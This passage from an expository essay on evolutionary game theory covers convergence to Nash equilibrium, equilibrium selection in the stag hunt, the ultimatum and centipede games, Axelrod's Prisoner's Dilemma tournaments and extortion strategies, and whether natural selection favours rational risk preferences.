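Suppose players 2 and 3 choose each of their actions equally often, but player 1 chooses her first action 51% of the time. She ought to move back to 50%. But in a slightly different game, where one of player 3's two ways of mismatching pays 1.04, player 1's equilibrium probability is 51%, so she ought to stay there. The games differ only in player 3's payoffs, which player 1's rule cannot use. Her own payoffs and the other players' behaviour are the same in both games, so she must act the same way in both, which means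 she stays at 51% in the first game instead of moving back to 50%.

The same holds for the other two players, so no player corrects her own small departures from equilibrium. The growth rates of small disturbances around the equilibrium therefore add up to zero. Convergence of the kind that Hart and Mas-Colell require is then impossible, because all of these rates would have to be negative.

The theorem applies to smooth, deterministic adjustment in continuous time that depends only on the current state. It shows that no single uncoupled rule of this kind converges to equilibrium in every game close to the example, even though each of those games has only one equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell note that uncoupled rules converge in some special classes of game, including two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, where a player who knows their own payoffs also knows their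 opponent's. The theorem likewise rules out little when a single population plays a symmetric game, because everybody has the same payoffs.

The result also bears on the older defence of equilibrium, which appeals to players' reasoning. If all players know their own payoffs and what the others are doing, and each chooses a best reply, they are in equilibrium. An uncoupled rule uses exactly this information, so having it does not ensure that players who start out of equilibrium will reach one.

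### Adding memory and chance

Play can reach equilibrium under rules outside the theorem's conditions. In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell allow players to experiment at random and to remember the last two periods. Play then reaches a pure equilibrium with certainty in every game that has one. Under one such rule, a player repeats her action if nobody changed theirs between the last two periods and hers was a best reply. Otherwise she chooses at random. Once everyone has played the same equilibrium twice in a row, nobody changes action again. This search has little in common with selection, because actions with low payoffs do not become rarer along the way. It can also take long, since 20 players with two actions each have over a million combinations to try.

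Players can also use memory to anticipate their opponents' behaviour. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) reviews rules in which players respond to where that behaviour is heading instead of where it is now. One of these rules reaches the mixed equilibrium in Hart and Mas-Colell's three-player counterexample. A later result covers every game made up of two-player interactions, provided it has an isolated equilibrium in which every player uses all their actions. For each such game, some rule of this kind leads players to that equilibrium if they start near it, but the result doesn't provide a single rule that works for all of these games.

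A third response is to require only that play stay close to an equilibrium, whether or not it converges. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) studies equilibria that are stable in this weaker sense, such as the one in Rock-Paper-Scissors when wins and losses are equal. In its two-player examples, a mixed equilibrium is stable in this way if and only if no other outcome would be better for both players. Cycling around an equilibrium therefore seems more likely to last when the players have no common interest in leaving it.

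### A game that defeats every rule

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, drop the restriction on what players know, so players may use everyone's payoffs and a rule designed for the particular game. The rule only has to be continuous and deterministic, and to leave the players where they are at every equilibrium. It counts as convergent only if some continuous measure of distance from equilibrium always falls when play is not at an equilibrium. This measure must also have the same value at any two equilibria connected by a continuous path of equilibria.

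Milionis and colleagues show that no rule meets these requirements in one game where two players have three actions each. The game's equilibria form a closed loop, while the set of all mixed strategies for the two players is a solid shape without holes. A rule that met the requirements would shrink the solid shape onto the loop. No continuous process can do that, just as nobody can pull a drumskin onto its rim without tearing it. So every rule for this game either fails to reach equilibrium from some starting points or gets there without a measure that falls in the required way.

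The theorem is narrow in scope because almost every game has a finite number of separate equilibria, and for those games Milionis and colleagues describe a rule that reaches equilibrium by picking one and moving straight towards it. They also extend the impossibility result to approximate equilibria, where it holds for a whole range of games instead of a single exceptional one. But the extension requires the rule to leave strategies unchanged at every approximate equilibrium, which is a strong requirement. The theorem does not apply to rules that use chance.

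Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) reinterpret the result in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*. They point out that if convergence means that play ends at an equilibrium from every starting point, the rule of heading straight for an equilibrium works in all games, including the one with the loop. The rule's defect is that someone has to find the equilibrium first. Computer scientists know of no method that does this in a reasonable time for all large games, and most believe that none exists. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that every convergent rule has a similar defect. They suggest that if each step were easy to compute, there would also be a fast way to find equilibria. They prove versions of this for particular kinds of rule, and show that a common style of proof is unlikely to settle the general case.

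The conjecture matters for selection because a strategy's growth depends only on current payoffs, which makes each step of selection easy to compute. If the conjecture is true and finding equilibria is as hard as most computer scientists believe, no such process can reach equilibrium in every game. A weaker conclusion doesn't need the conjecture. If a simple selection process always came close to equilibrium quickly, a computer could find approximate equilibria quickly by simulating it, which is also thought to be impossible in general. If that is right, even a process that always converged would take impractically long in some large games.

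Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2018), in *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets*, propose to predict, instead of equilibrium, the states that a process can keep returning to if it receives arbitrarily small nudges. Every process has such states and ends up among them, but the prediction can be uninformative. In Rock-Paper-Scissors with equal wins and losses, small nudges can carry the population from any orbit to any other, so the prediction includes every possible mix.

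### The stag hunt

When selection does lead to equilibrium, the game may have more than one. The standard example, the stag hunt, comes from Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a hare alone. In a two-player version, each player gets 4 if both hunt stag. A player who hunts stag alone gets 0, and a player who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other does.

Everyone hunting stag is a strict equilibrium, and so is everyone hunting hare. If a share s of the population hunts stag, stag hunters earn 4s on average and hare hunters earn 3, so stag spreads only if s is above 75%. At 75% the two strategies earn the same, so this mix is also an equilibrium, but any small disturbance leads the population to all stag or all hare. If every starting share were equally likely, the population would end up hunting hare three times out of four, although everyone would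 be better off if all hunted stag.

Stag is the *payoff-dominant* equilibrium, because it gives everyone more. Hare is the *risk-dominant* one, because it is the better choice for a player who thinks her partner is equally likely to choose stag or hare. Rational players could defend either choice. Under the replicator equation, which equilibrium a population reaches depends on how many of its members play each strategy at the start.

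### Rare mistakes

Weibull describes two models from 1993, one by Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob and the other by Peyton Young, in which history may stop mattering if players occasionally make mistakes. In a simple version of the Kandori, Mailath and Rob model, each player in a finite population plays the best reply to what the population did in the previous period, but with a small probability she does the opposite by mistake. Young's players instead respond to a sample of past play.

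Suppose 20 players are all hunting stag. If six of them hunt hare by mistake in the same period, only 70% still hunt stag, and everyone's best reply is now hare. To return to hunting stag, 16 players would have to hunt stag by mistake in the same period. As mistakes become rarer, 16 simultaneous mistakes become far less likely than six, so in the long run the population spends almost all its time hunting hare, wherever it started. In games with two strategies and two strict equilibria, this process selects the risk-dominant equilibrium. An equilibrium is *stochastically stable* if the long-run share of time the population spends there does not shrink to zero as mistakes become rare.

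The obvious objection is that the long run may be too long to matter. The average time before 20 or 100 stag hunters switch to hare can be calculated from the chance of enough mistakes in one period:

| Players | Chance of a mistake | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | About 90 periods |
| 20 | 1% | About 29 million periods |
| 100 | 10% | About 240,000 periods |
| 100 | 1% | About 3 × 10²⁸ periods |

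With 100 players and a 1% mistake rate, a population that starts by hunting stag will keep doing so for longer than anyone could observe. The prediction is therefore most precise when mistakes are very rare, which is also when it takes longest to come true.

The wait can be much shorter if players interact only with their neighbours, as Glenn Ellison showed in 1993. Suppose the stag hunters stand in a circle and each responds to the two people beside her. Hare is a player's best reply if at least one of her neighbours hunts hare. If two adjacent players switch to hare by mistake, each gives the other a reason to continue, and the people on either side of them switch next. Two mistakes are therefore enough to spread hare around the whole circle, however many players there are.

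Another objection, made by James Bergin and Barton Lipman in 1996, is that the result requires mistakes to become rare at the same rate in every state. Suppose hare hunters make mistakes with probability ε, but stag hunters are more careful and make them with probability ε⁴. Six mistakes by stag hunters then have a probability of roughly ε²⁴, which for small ε is far less than the ε¹⁶ for sixteen mistakes by hare hunters, so the population spends almost all its time hunting stag. A modeller can get either result by choosing suitable rates. Eric van Damme and Weibull replied with a theory of where mistakes come from. If players can avoid mistakes through effort, and choose how much care to take, the risk-dominant equilibrium is selected again as the effort required becomes small.

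How players choose strategies can affect which equilibrium is selected as much as their mistakes do. Weibull reports that Robson and Vega-Redondo changed the model so that players meet in random pairs and copy whoever did best. If two hare hunters switch to stag by mistake and happen to meet, they earn 4 while everyone else earns at most 3, so the others copy them. A few hare hunters in a population of stag hunters earn only 3, and nobody copies them as long as some pair of stag hunters still earns 4. This process selects stag much faster than the one with best replies and mistakes selects hare.

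## Games with several moves and repeated games

In the games so far, each player makes a single choice. In a game with several moves, a strategy also has to specify what a player would do in situations that may never arise. Selection depends only on the payoffs that players receive, so a bad response to a move that nobody makes does not lower a player's payoff and can persist.

### A small ultimatum game

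In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If she rejects it, both get nothing. Suppose the sum is 10, and the proposer can offer either 5, which every responder accepts, or 2. Responders differ only in whether they accept 2.

*Backward induction* solves a game of several moves from the last move to the first, assuming a best choice at each. A responder who faces the low offer gets 2 by accepting and 0 by rejecting, so she accepts. A proposer who foresees this makes the low offer. But the game has other Nash equilibria. If more than three eighths of responders would reject the low offer, a proposer who makes it earns less than 5 on average, so every proposer does best to offer an equal split. The threat of rejection deters low offers, although a rational responder would not carry it out.

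Rejecting is weakly dominated, because it costs 2 when the offer is low and nothing otherwise. Let ℓ be the share of proposers who make the low offer and a the share of responders who accept it. Accepting then earns 2ℓ more than rejecting on average. With separate populations of proposers and responders, the replicator equation gives

d/dt ln(a/(1 − a)) = 2ℓ

d/dt ln(ℓ/(1 − ℓ)) = 8a − 5

The outcome depends on whether low offers disappear before rejecters do. Suppose half the proposers start with low offers and 30% of responders accept them. Low offers at first earn 2.4 on average and equal splits earn 5, so low offers soon die out. By then accepters have risen only to about 47%, and they stop increasing because they no longer earn more than rejecters. If half the responders accept at the start, however, accepters pass five eighths while low offers are still common. Low offers then earn more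 than equal splits and take over. When half the proposers start with low offers, low offers take over only if more than about 34% of responders accept them at the start.

### What happens when someone keeps testing the threat

The threat survives in this example because low offers vanish completely. If something kept them at 1% of all offers, the share of accepters would rise from 47% to 62.5% in about 32 units of time, and low offers would then start to earn more than higher ones. Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, asked whether the threat can survive when low offers keep appearing.

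In the model of Gale and colleagues, players divide a sum of 40. Proposers can offer any whole number from 1 to 40, and each responder has a minimum offer she will accept. Backward induction predicts an offer of 1. Both populations follow the replicator equation and start evenly spread over all 40 strategies, but a fixed fraction of each population, called the noise level, misreads the game while learning and picks up a strategy at random. Gale and colleagues tried noise levels from 0.01% to 10%.

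| Responders' noise compared with proposers' | Offer on which proposers settle |
|---|---|
| At least ten times as high | 9 |
| Equal | 7 |
| One tenth as high | 2 or 3 |
| One hundredth as high or less | 1 |

With no noise in either population, proposers also settle on offering 9. Responders almost never reject this offer, and many would accept less, but enough would reject a lower offer to make it unprofitable for proposers.

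A smaller game, in which the proposer can split the sum 2-2 or 3-1, shows why the ratio of noise levels matters. Noise among proposers produces low offers, which favour responders who accept them. Noise among responders pulls them towards an even mix of accepting and rejecting low offers, which makes the equal split pay proposers more. When both noise levels are small, the equal split survives only if responders are more than about 5.8 times as noisy as proposers. For the game with splits of 5-5 and 8-2, the ratio is about 7.9. The full game is more favourable to generous offers, since equal noise is enough to sustain an offer of 7. *Using Minigames to Explain Imperfect Outcomes in the Ultimatum Game* argues that small versions explain the full game properly only when analysed as parts of it.

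Gale and colleagues expect responders to be noisier because people pay less attention when less is at stake, and a responder facing a low offer loses little by making a mistake. When noise depended on the stakes, proposers who started from an even spread settled on 9 at every setting.

Gale and colleagues stress that the figure of 9 means little, because it depends on which strategies confused players pick up. It is also lower than what people offer. In the first ultimatum experiment, which Werner Güth and colleagues published in 1982, the most common offer was half. Gale and colleagues suggest that people bring habits from everyday bargaining, where responders have more power. A rival explanation is that people dislike unfair offers. If so, money would not be the whole payoff, and rejecting them might not be dominated.

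The Best Shot game gives some evidence for the account based on noise. Two players contribute to a shared good, but only the larger contribution counts. In a simplified version, the first player can contribute a lot, which leaves her with 0.4 and the second player with 3.7. If she does not, the second player can either contribute, which reverses these payoffs, or refuse, which leaves both with nothing. The threat of refusal can make the first player contribute only if at least 89% of second players would carry it out. Noise that pulls second players towards an even mix of contributing and refusing cannot keep the share that high, but in the 3-1 ultimatum game, a third of responders is enough to make the threat work. In experiments by Vesna Prasnikar and Alvin Roth, play was close to backward induction in the Best Shot game and far from it in the ultimatum game. This fits the model, although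 Prasnikar and Roth explained it as a concern for fairness that strategic incentives can override.

### Backward induction in longer games

In *The Dynamic (In)Stability of Backwards Induction*, Cressman and Schlag (1998) studied the replicator equation with rare shocks that slightly change the share of each strategy. They found that this process fully justifies backward induction only in simple games, with two players, two actions at each decision and at most three decisions in a row. In some longer games, the process does not select between the backward-induction outcome and other Nash equilibria. An earlier version of the paper gives an example in which some populations start close to the backward-induction outcome, move away and never return.

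The small ultimatum game is simple in this sense, yet Gale and colleagues found that equal splits can survive in it. The kind of noise probably explains the difference. Occasional shocks with no fixed direction will eventually push the share of accepters past the threshold, but steady noise can keep pulling responders back towards an even mix.

Hart (2002), in *Evolutionary Dynamics and Backward Induction*, reached a much more favourable result for games of any length. In his model, each decision point has its own population. In each period, one randomly chosen member of each population may switch to an action that currently earns more, or may mutate to a random action. Hart proved that as mutations become rare and populations large, almost everyone plays the backward-induction action almost all the time, even at decision points that play rarely reaches. His proof requires the expected number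 of mutations per generation to stay above some positive level, but Gorodeisky (2006), in *Evolutionary Stability for Large Populations and Backward Induction*, removed that condition.

Large populations help because each mutant waits a long time for another chance to change. Suppose a million proposers all offer equal splits, and in each period one of them is chosen and mutates with probability 1 in 100,000. Half of the mutants make low offers, and each keeps doing so for about a million periods. About five proposers are therefore making low offers at any time, so responders who reject low offers almost always earn slightly less than those who accept them. If a decision point lies several unusual moves away, the mutations needed to reach it do not have to happen together, because the first mutant is usually still there when the next one appears.

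But five low offers in a million give accepters an advantage of only 0.00001. In Hart's model, a responder who reconsiders is as likely to switch for this advantage as for one of 2, because selection depends only on which action is better, not by how much. Under the replicator equation, such a small advantage has almost no effect, and slight noise among responders could outweigh it. Hart's theorem still holds if players are more likely to take up a better action when it is common, as imitators might be. He leaves processes that depend on the size of payoff differences for further study, and notes that selection in them may be weaker in large populations.

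Mailath concluded in 1997 that evolutionary game theory gives little support to backward induction. Hart's later theorem contradicts this for players who respond to even the smallest difference in payoff, but Mailath's conclusion still seems right for players who overlook small differences.

### The centipede game

The economist Robert Rosenthal invented a game in which backward induction gives an especially strange answer. Ken Binmore named it the centipede game, according to *Social Value Induction and Cooperation in the Centipede Game*, because a diagram of it looks like a creature with many legs. Two players take turns to stop or pass. Each pass makes the total larger, but a player who passes gets less if the other stops next. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey used these payoffs in an experiment that they published in 1992:

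| How the game ends | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| First player stops at move 1 | $0.40 | $0.10 |
| Second player stops at move 2 | $0.20 | $0.80 |
| First player stops at move 3 | $1.60 | $0.40 |
| Second player stops at move 4 | $0.80 | $3.20 |
| Nobody stops | $6.40 | $1.60 |

At move 4, the second player gets more by stopping. The first player should therefore stop at move 3, the second at move 2, and the first at move 1, which leaves them with a total of 50 cents instead of $8. Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, proved that the first player stops at once if it is common knowledge that players will choose rationally at every point that play actually reaches. Sandholm, Izquierdo and Izquierdo (2019) point out that such assumptions are strong, because players must keep believing that everyone will maximise their payoff from now on, even after many moves that suggest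 otherwise. In McKelvey and Palfrey's four-move games, only about 7% of pairs stopped at the first move, and most stopped at the second or third.

In the centipede game, selection can favour passing if a few players always pass. Suppose 4% of second players do so and the rest stop at their first chance. A first player who always passes then earns 0.04 × $6.40 + 0.96 × $0.20, or about 45 cents, while one who stops at once earns 40 cents. So the occasional unusual moves that support backward induction in the ultimatum game can undermine it in the centipede game if they are only slightly more common. Hart's theorem avoids this problem by assuming that mutations are very rare.

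Rand and Nowak modelled selection in the centipede game in *Evolutionary dynamics in finite populations can explain the full range of cooperative behaviors* (2012). They found that selection in finite populations can favour players who stop late or never stop, and that adjusting one parameter was enough to reproduce behaviour in two experiments with people. *The Evolution of Cooperation in the Centipede Game with Finite Populations* also finds that finite populations can explain partial cooperation, which the standard infinite ones fail to explain. A good fit does not show that selection produced the behaviour, because people may pass out of concern for the pair's joint earnings. *Team reasoning*, another study of the game, notes that people often cooperate in one-off experiments with anonymous strangers.

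### Axelrod's tournaments

If two players know that they will play the Prisoner's Dilemma exactly ten times, backward induction implies that they should defect in every round. Neither has a reason to cooperate in round ten, so cooperating in round nine cannot win any later reward, and so on back to the first round. This argument starts from a known last round, so it does not apply if the players do not know which round will be the last.

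Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier. Fourteen programs and one that chose at random played each other in games of 200 rounds. Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament with 62 entries and no fixed last round, and tit-for-tat won again.

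Tit-for-tat never outscored its opponent in a game, because it never defects more often than its opponent does. It won on total score by cooperating with most of the other programs and limiting its losses against the rest. Axelrod then simulated selection among the entries in the second tournament by making each one's share of the next generation proportional to its current share times its average score. A program called Harrington, which exploited programs that retaliated weakly, spread at first but declined as those programs died out. Tit-for-tat became the most common strategy, and its share was still growing after 1,000 generations.

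A strategy's success depended on which other programs entered, though. Axelrod found that tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it. In the second tournament it came 24th, because some of the new programs exploited its tolerance of single defections.

Axelrod and the biologist W. D. Hamilton gave a more general analysis in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1981). Let w be the probability that there is another round. In a population that plays tit-for-tat, everyone earns 3 per round, or 3/(1 − w) per game. A constant defector earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is no better if w is at least 1/2. A player who alternates between defecting and cooperating earns 5 and 0 in turn, which is no better if w is at least 2/3. Axelrod and Hamilton showed that no other mutant does better than the better of these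 two, so tit-for-tat resists any single mutant when w is at least 2/3.

Constant defection also resists single mutants, so cooperation needs another way to start. If games last ten rounds on average, two tit-for-tat players earn 30 each, a tit-for-tat player earns 9 against a defector, and two defectors earn 10 each. Rare tit-for-tat players therefore do better than the defectors around them if more than 1 in 21 of their games are with each other. Kinship or living close together could make them meet that often.

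### Why no strategy lasts

In a population where everyone plays tit-for-tat, nobody defects, so nobody has to retaliate, and a player who always cooperates earns exactly as much as everyone else. As in the ultimatum game, selection does not preserve a response that nobody triggers, so unconditional cooperators can become common by chance. With an average of ten rounds, a defector earns 14 against tit-for-tat and 50 against an unconditional cooperator, while the other players earn 30 against each other. Defectors can therefore invade once unconditional cooperators exceed about 44% of the population.

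Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum proved in 1987 that no pure strategy in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is evolutionarily stable when future rounds matter enough. Axelrod and Hamilton had tested mutants one at a time, but Boyd and Lorberbaum considered several at once. Suppose a population plays tit-for-tat, and a few players use a suspicious version that defects in the first round. The two versions then take turns defecting, and if games last ten rounds on average, tit-for-tat earns about 23.7 against the suspicious version. Tit-for-two-tats does not retaliate after the first defection and earns 27. It does as well as tit-for-tat against everyone else, so it becomes more common as long as suspicious players keep appearing.

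The same reasoning applies to any pure strategy, because two players who both use it follow only one path through the game. Some other strategy behaves identically along that path and differently elsewhere. Whether the difference gives that other strategy an advantage depends on which other mutants are present, and Boyd and Lorberbaum showed that there is always a possible mutant that makes it an advantage.

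In a 2016 paper, Julián García and Matthijs van Veelen extended this from single strategies to the long-run behaviour of a population. They proved that, if the future matters enough, mutants can displace any equilibrium of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in two steps. A first mutant does as well as the incumbents and spreads by chance, and its presence then gives a second mutant an advantage. In their simulations, finite populations kept moving from one strategy to another, some cooperative and some not. Since no strategy wins permanently, it is more useful to predict how much of the time a population cooperates.

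Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010), in *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, simulated players whose genes set their probabilities of cooperating after each possible outcome of a round. Populations evolved towards either cooperation or defection, depending on the mutation rate, how quickly players were replaced and how much they remembered.

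In 1989 Boyd showed that some strategies become evolutionarily stable if players sometimes defect or cooperate by accident. With such accidents, every possible situation in the game sometimes arises, so a bad response to any of them lowers a strategy's fitness.

### Beating an opponent and spreading

In 2012 the computer scientist William Press and the physicist Freeman Dyson described strategies that seemed to guarantee victory in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. An *extortion strategy* ensures that a player's gain over the mutual-defection payoff is a fixed multiple of her opponent's gain, whatever the opponent does. The player needs to remember only the last round. The table gives one of their examples, where x is the extortioner's payoff in the last round and y is her opponent's.

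| Last round | Chance that she cooperates next | Change in her chance of cooperating | 3(y − 1) − (x − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 22/26 | −4/26 | 4 |
| Only she cooperated | 13/26 | −13/26 | 13 |
| Only her opponent cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | −7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column compares her chance of cooperating next with her last move, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. These changes must average zero over a long game, because her rate of cooperation cannot keep rising or falling. The last column is always −26 times the third, so it also averages zero. Her average gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is therefore three times her opponent's.

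An opponent who wants to earn more can do so only by earning her three times as much extra, and his best reply is to cooperate in every round. He then averages 1.91 and she averages 3.73. Extortion works well against a single opponent who adjusts to it. The payoffs per round in longer games show why it does not work in a population:

| Payoff to the row player | Against extortioner | Against unconditional cooperator | Against tit-for-tat |
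|---|---|---|---|
| **Extortioner** | 1 | 3.73 | 1 |
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 1.91 | 3 | 3 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Two extortioners end up defecting against each other and earn 1 each. In a large population of extortioners, an unconditional cooperator earns less than each opponent it meets, but it earns 1.91 per game while the extortioners earn 1 against each other, so cooperators spread. If these were the only two types, the population would settle at four ninths extortioners. Constant defectors would then earn more than either type and invade. In a population of two, however, the extortioner earns 3.73 and the cooperator 1.91, so an imitator would copy the extortioner. As with spite, lowering a rival's payoff helps a strategy to spread only when the rival is a large part of the competition.

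Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze made this case in their 2013 paper "Evolutionary instability of zero-determinant strategies demonstrates that winning is not everything". They found that extortioners could persist if they recognised one another and cooperated among themselves, but that other players would then evolve ways to defeat this recognition.

In the same year, Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin found that selection favours an opposite kind of strategy, which they called generous. A generous player ensures that when both players fall short of the mutual-cooperation payoff of 3, she falls short by more. For instance, if her shortfall is always twice her opponent's, a constant defector averages 1.89 against her while she averages 0.78. She can never outscore her opponent, but generous players earn 3 with each other, so when they are common they do better than the defector. Stewart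 and Plotkin showed that in all but the smallest populations, selection does not favour the replacement of these strategies by any mutant. This is consistent with García and van Veelen's result, because mutants that do equally well can still spread by chance.

Extortion can still help a population escape from defection. Extortioners earn as much against defectors as constant defectors do, so they can become common by chance. Cooperation can then begin to spread, because cooperators earn 1.91 from extortioners but nothing from defectors. Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013), in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, found that extortioners in sufficiently large populations help selfish players give way to compliant ones, who make sure they never earn more than their opponents. But unconditional cooperators can then replace the compliant players, which lets selfish strategies back in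 and restarts the cycle.

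## Whether selection favours rational preferences and reasoning

In most of the models so far, each individual inherits a strategy for one game. Animals and people face many situations, so they are better modelled as inheriting ways of choosing, such as a rule for handling risk, a set of preferences or an ability to predict others. If selection favoured rational ways of choosing, the selection argument would support more than as-if rationality in familiar games, because a rational chooser should also do well in games she has never played.

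### When everyone shares the same luck

Expected-utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under risk. A rational agent gives each outcome a number, its utility, and chooses the option with the highest average utility. The evolutionary counterpart is to choose whatever yields the most offspring on average. Whether selection favours this depends on whether individuals face the risk separately or together.

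Suppose a risky type multiplies by 3 in a good year and by 0.2 in a bad year, with equal chances, while a safe type multiplies by 1.1 every year. The risky type multiplies by 1.6 a year on average. If individuals have their good and bad years independently, about half of a large population does well each year, so the population multiplies by about 1.6 a year, or by about 12,000 over 20 years. But if the weather gives everyone a good or a bad year together, one year of each kind multiplies the population by 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, which is a growth factor of √0.6, or about 0.77, per year. After ten good years and ten bad ones, the risky type has shrunk to 0.6% of its original size, while the safe type has grown almost sevenfold.

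The 0.77 is a *geometric mean*, the constant yearly factor that would produce the same final result. The risky type's expected number after 100 years is still far higher than the safe type's, but almost all of that expectation comes from a few extremely lucky histories. If the two types start out equally common, the risky type has only about a 0.6% chance of being ahead after 100 years.

Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, worked out which attitude to risk is favoured by selection. In a fixed environment, where risks strike individuals independently, selection favours the type with the most expected offspring. Its choices obey expected-utility theory, with expected offspring as the utility. If all risks strike everyone alike, selection favours the type with the highest average logarithm of offspring, which also maximises expected utility, with the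 logarithm as the utility function. Sinn (2003), in *Weber's Law and the Biological Evolution of Risk Preferences*, offers a proof that a population with any other preference will almost certainly disappear relative to one with logarithmic utility.

Expected-utility theory fails to predict which choices selection favours when people share some risks but not others. Suppose gamble X gives each individual 3 or 0.2 offspring, depending on her own coin toss, and gamble Y gives 3.5 or 0.3, depending on a single toss for everyone. Y has better prizes at the same odds, so every expected-utility maximiser who prefers having more offspring of her own would choose it. But selection favours X, because a type that chooses X has a long-run growth factor of (3 + 0.2)/2 = 1.6 per generation, while a type that chooses Y has one of √(3.5 × 0.3), about 1.02.

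Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, gives the general criterion. If environment s occurs with probability πₛ, and a type's members average mₛ offspring in it, selection favours the type with the highest

Σ πₛ ln mₛ

Risks that affect individuals separately average out inside mₛ and do no harm, but the logarithm penalises risks they share. To evaluate a gamble this way, a chooser would have to know how it affects others as well as herself.

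Shared risk can also favour randomising. Robson describes an example by the economist Theodore Bergstrom, in which squirrels gather nuts for a winter of uncertain length. Gathering is dangerous, so a squirrel that stores enough for a long winter has a 1/2 chance of surviving the autumn. One that stores only enough for a short winter has a 3/4 chance, but starves if the winter is long. If one winter in 100 is long, a type that always stores little will eventually die out. In the type that grows fastest, each squirrel stores a lot with probability 3%. This type's geometric-mean survival is about 71% a year, compared with 50% for a type that always stores a lot.

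A squirrel that stores a lot has a 50% chance of surviving the year, while its neighbours that store little have about a 74% chance. An observer who studied individual squirrels would conclude that the 3% that store a lot were making a mistake. *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* makes the general point that behaviour can be irrational from the individual's perspective without being irrational from the population's.

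These results depend on the timing of reproduction. *On the biological foundation of risk preferences* (Robatto and Szentes, 2017) distinguishes two kinds of shared risk, environmental variation and disasters. If the environment only raises and lowers the rate at which individuals reproduce from moment to moment, the population grows at the average of those rates, whether they vary among individuals or over time for everyone. Expected-utility theory therefore still holds in this case. Selection still works more strongly against shared risk when it comes from disasters, because they remove much of a population at once. Robson's exception is therefore most important for organisms that a single season can nearly wipe out.

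### Rules that look irrational in the laboratory

Selection acts on how well a rule performs across all the situations in which a population uses it. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, use this to explain some of animals' bad decisions. Of several rules that do well where they evolved, some may do very badly in a new environment such as a laboratory. A trained AI system can have the same problem outside its training environment.

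Houston and colleagues illustrate this with the debate over the matching law, the claim that animals divide their effort among options in proportion to the rewards they have received from each. An animal could come to do this by shifting its effort towards whichever option has rewarded it more per try. If every option gives rewards at a fixed rate, the animal ends up using only the best one, which is ideal.

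Suppose, though, that an animal presses one of two levers each second. The first gives a reward on 20% of presses. The second has a 10% chance each second of loading a reward, which then stays there until the animal collects it. An animal that follows the rule keeps shifting until the same share of presses are rewarded on both levers. This happens when it presses the second lever 44% of the time, at random moments. It then gets a reward on 20% of its presses, the same as if it pressed only the first lever. If it pressed the second lever only 14% of the time, it would get a reward on about 23% of its presses.

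Some choices look irrational even when an animal is doing as well as possible. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, 2014) shows that an animal which maximises its rate of food gain can violate two axioms of rational choice. *Transitivity* requires that an animal which prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives* requires that adding another option does not change the preference between the first two. This can happen because the current options indicate what food will be available soon.

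For example, suppose an animal finds food of different sizes, and larger items take longer to eat. While it eats, it can't search for other food, which would bring in an expected 1.2 units of energy a minute in a rich place and 0.5 in a poor one.

| Item | Energy | Minutes to eat | Net gain in a rich place | Net gain in a poor place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 4 | 1 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| **B** | 7 | 4 | 2.2 | 5 |
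| **C** | 11 | 8 | 1.4 | 7 |
| **D** | 1 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.5 |

Smaller items are better in rich places, because time is valuable there, and larger ones are better in poor places, except for D, which is never best. If A and B usually appear together in rich places, the animal should choose A over B. If B and C also usually appear together in rich places, it should choose B over C. But if A and C appear together in poor places, it should choose C over A, so its preferences form a cycle. D can also change the animal's choice, even though the animal would never choose D. If A, B and D appear together only in poor places, the animal should switch from A to B when D is present.

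Whether these choices are irrational depends on how an observer describes the options. The choices are inconsistent if "A" means item A wherever it appears. But if the description includes what the animal can expect to find next, A in a rich place and A in a poor place are different options, and the animal always chooses the one with the higher net gain. Huneman and Martens (2017), in *The behavioural ecology of irrational behaviours*, argue that one can often redescribe such cases so that the animal violates no axiom. Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments*, add that the axioms concern one-off choices. One such choice could be which rule to follow for a whole lifetime, and a consistent chooser might pick a rule that produces circular choices in experiments.

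This defence works well for the rule, but not for every choice the rule produces. In an experiment where the items on offer do not predict what comes next, an animal that responds as if they did loses food.

Redescription can also explain too much, since anyone free to adjust an agent's beliefs and preferences can make almost any behaviour count as rational, an objection Galeazzi and Franke note in *Smart Representations*. The redescription therefore needs independent support, such as evidence that the options on offer predict future food in the wild. Fawcett and colleagues suggest comparing species, because many of these biases should be stronger in animals that depend on clumped, short-lived food, such as nectar feeders, than in grazers with a steady supply.

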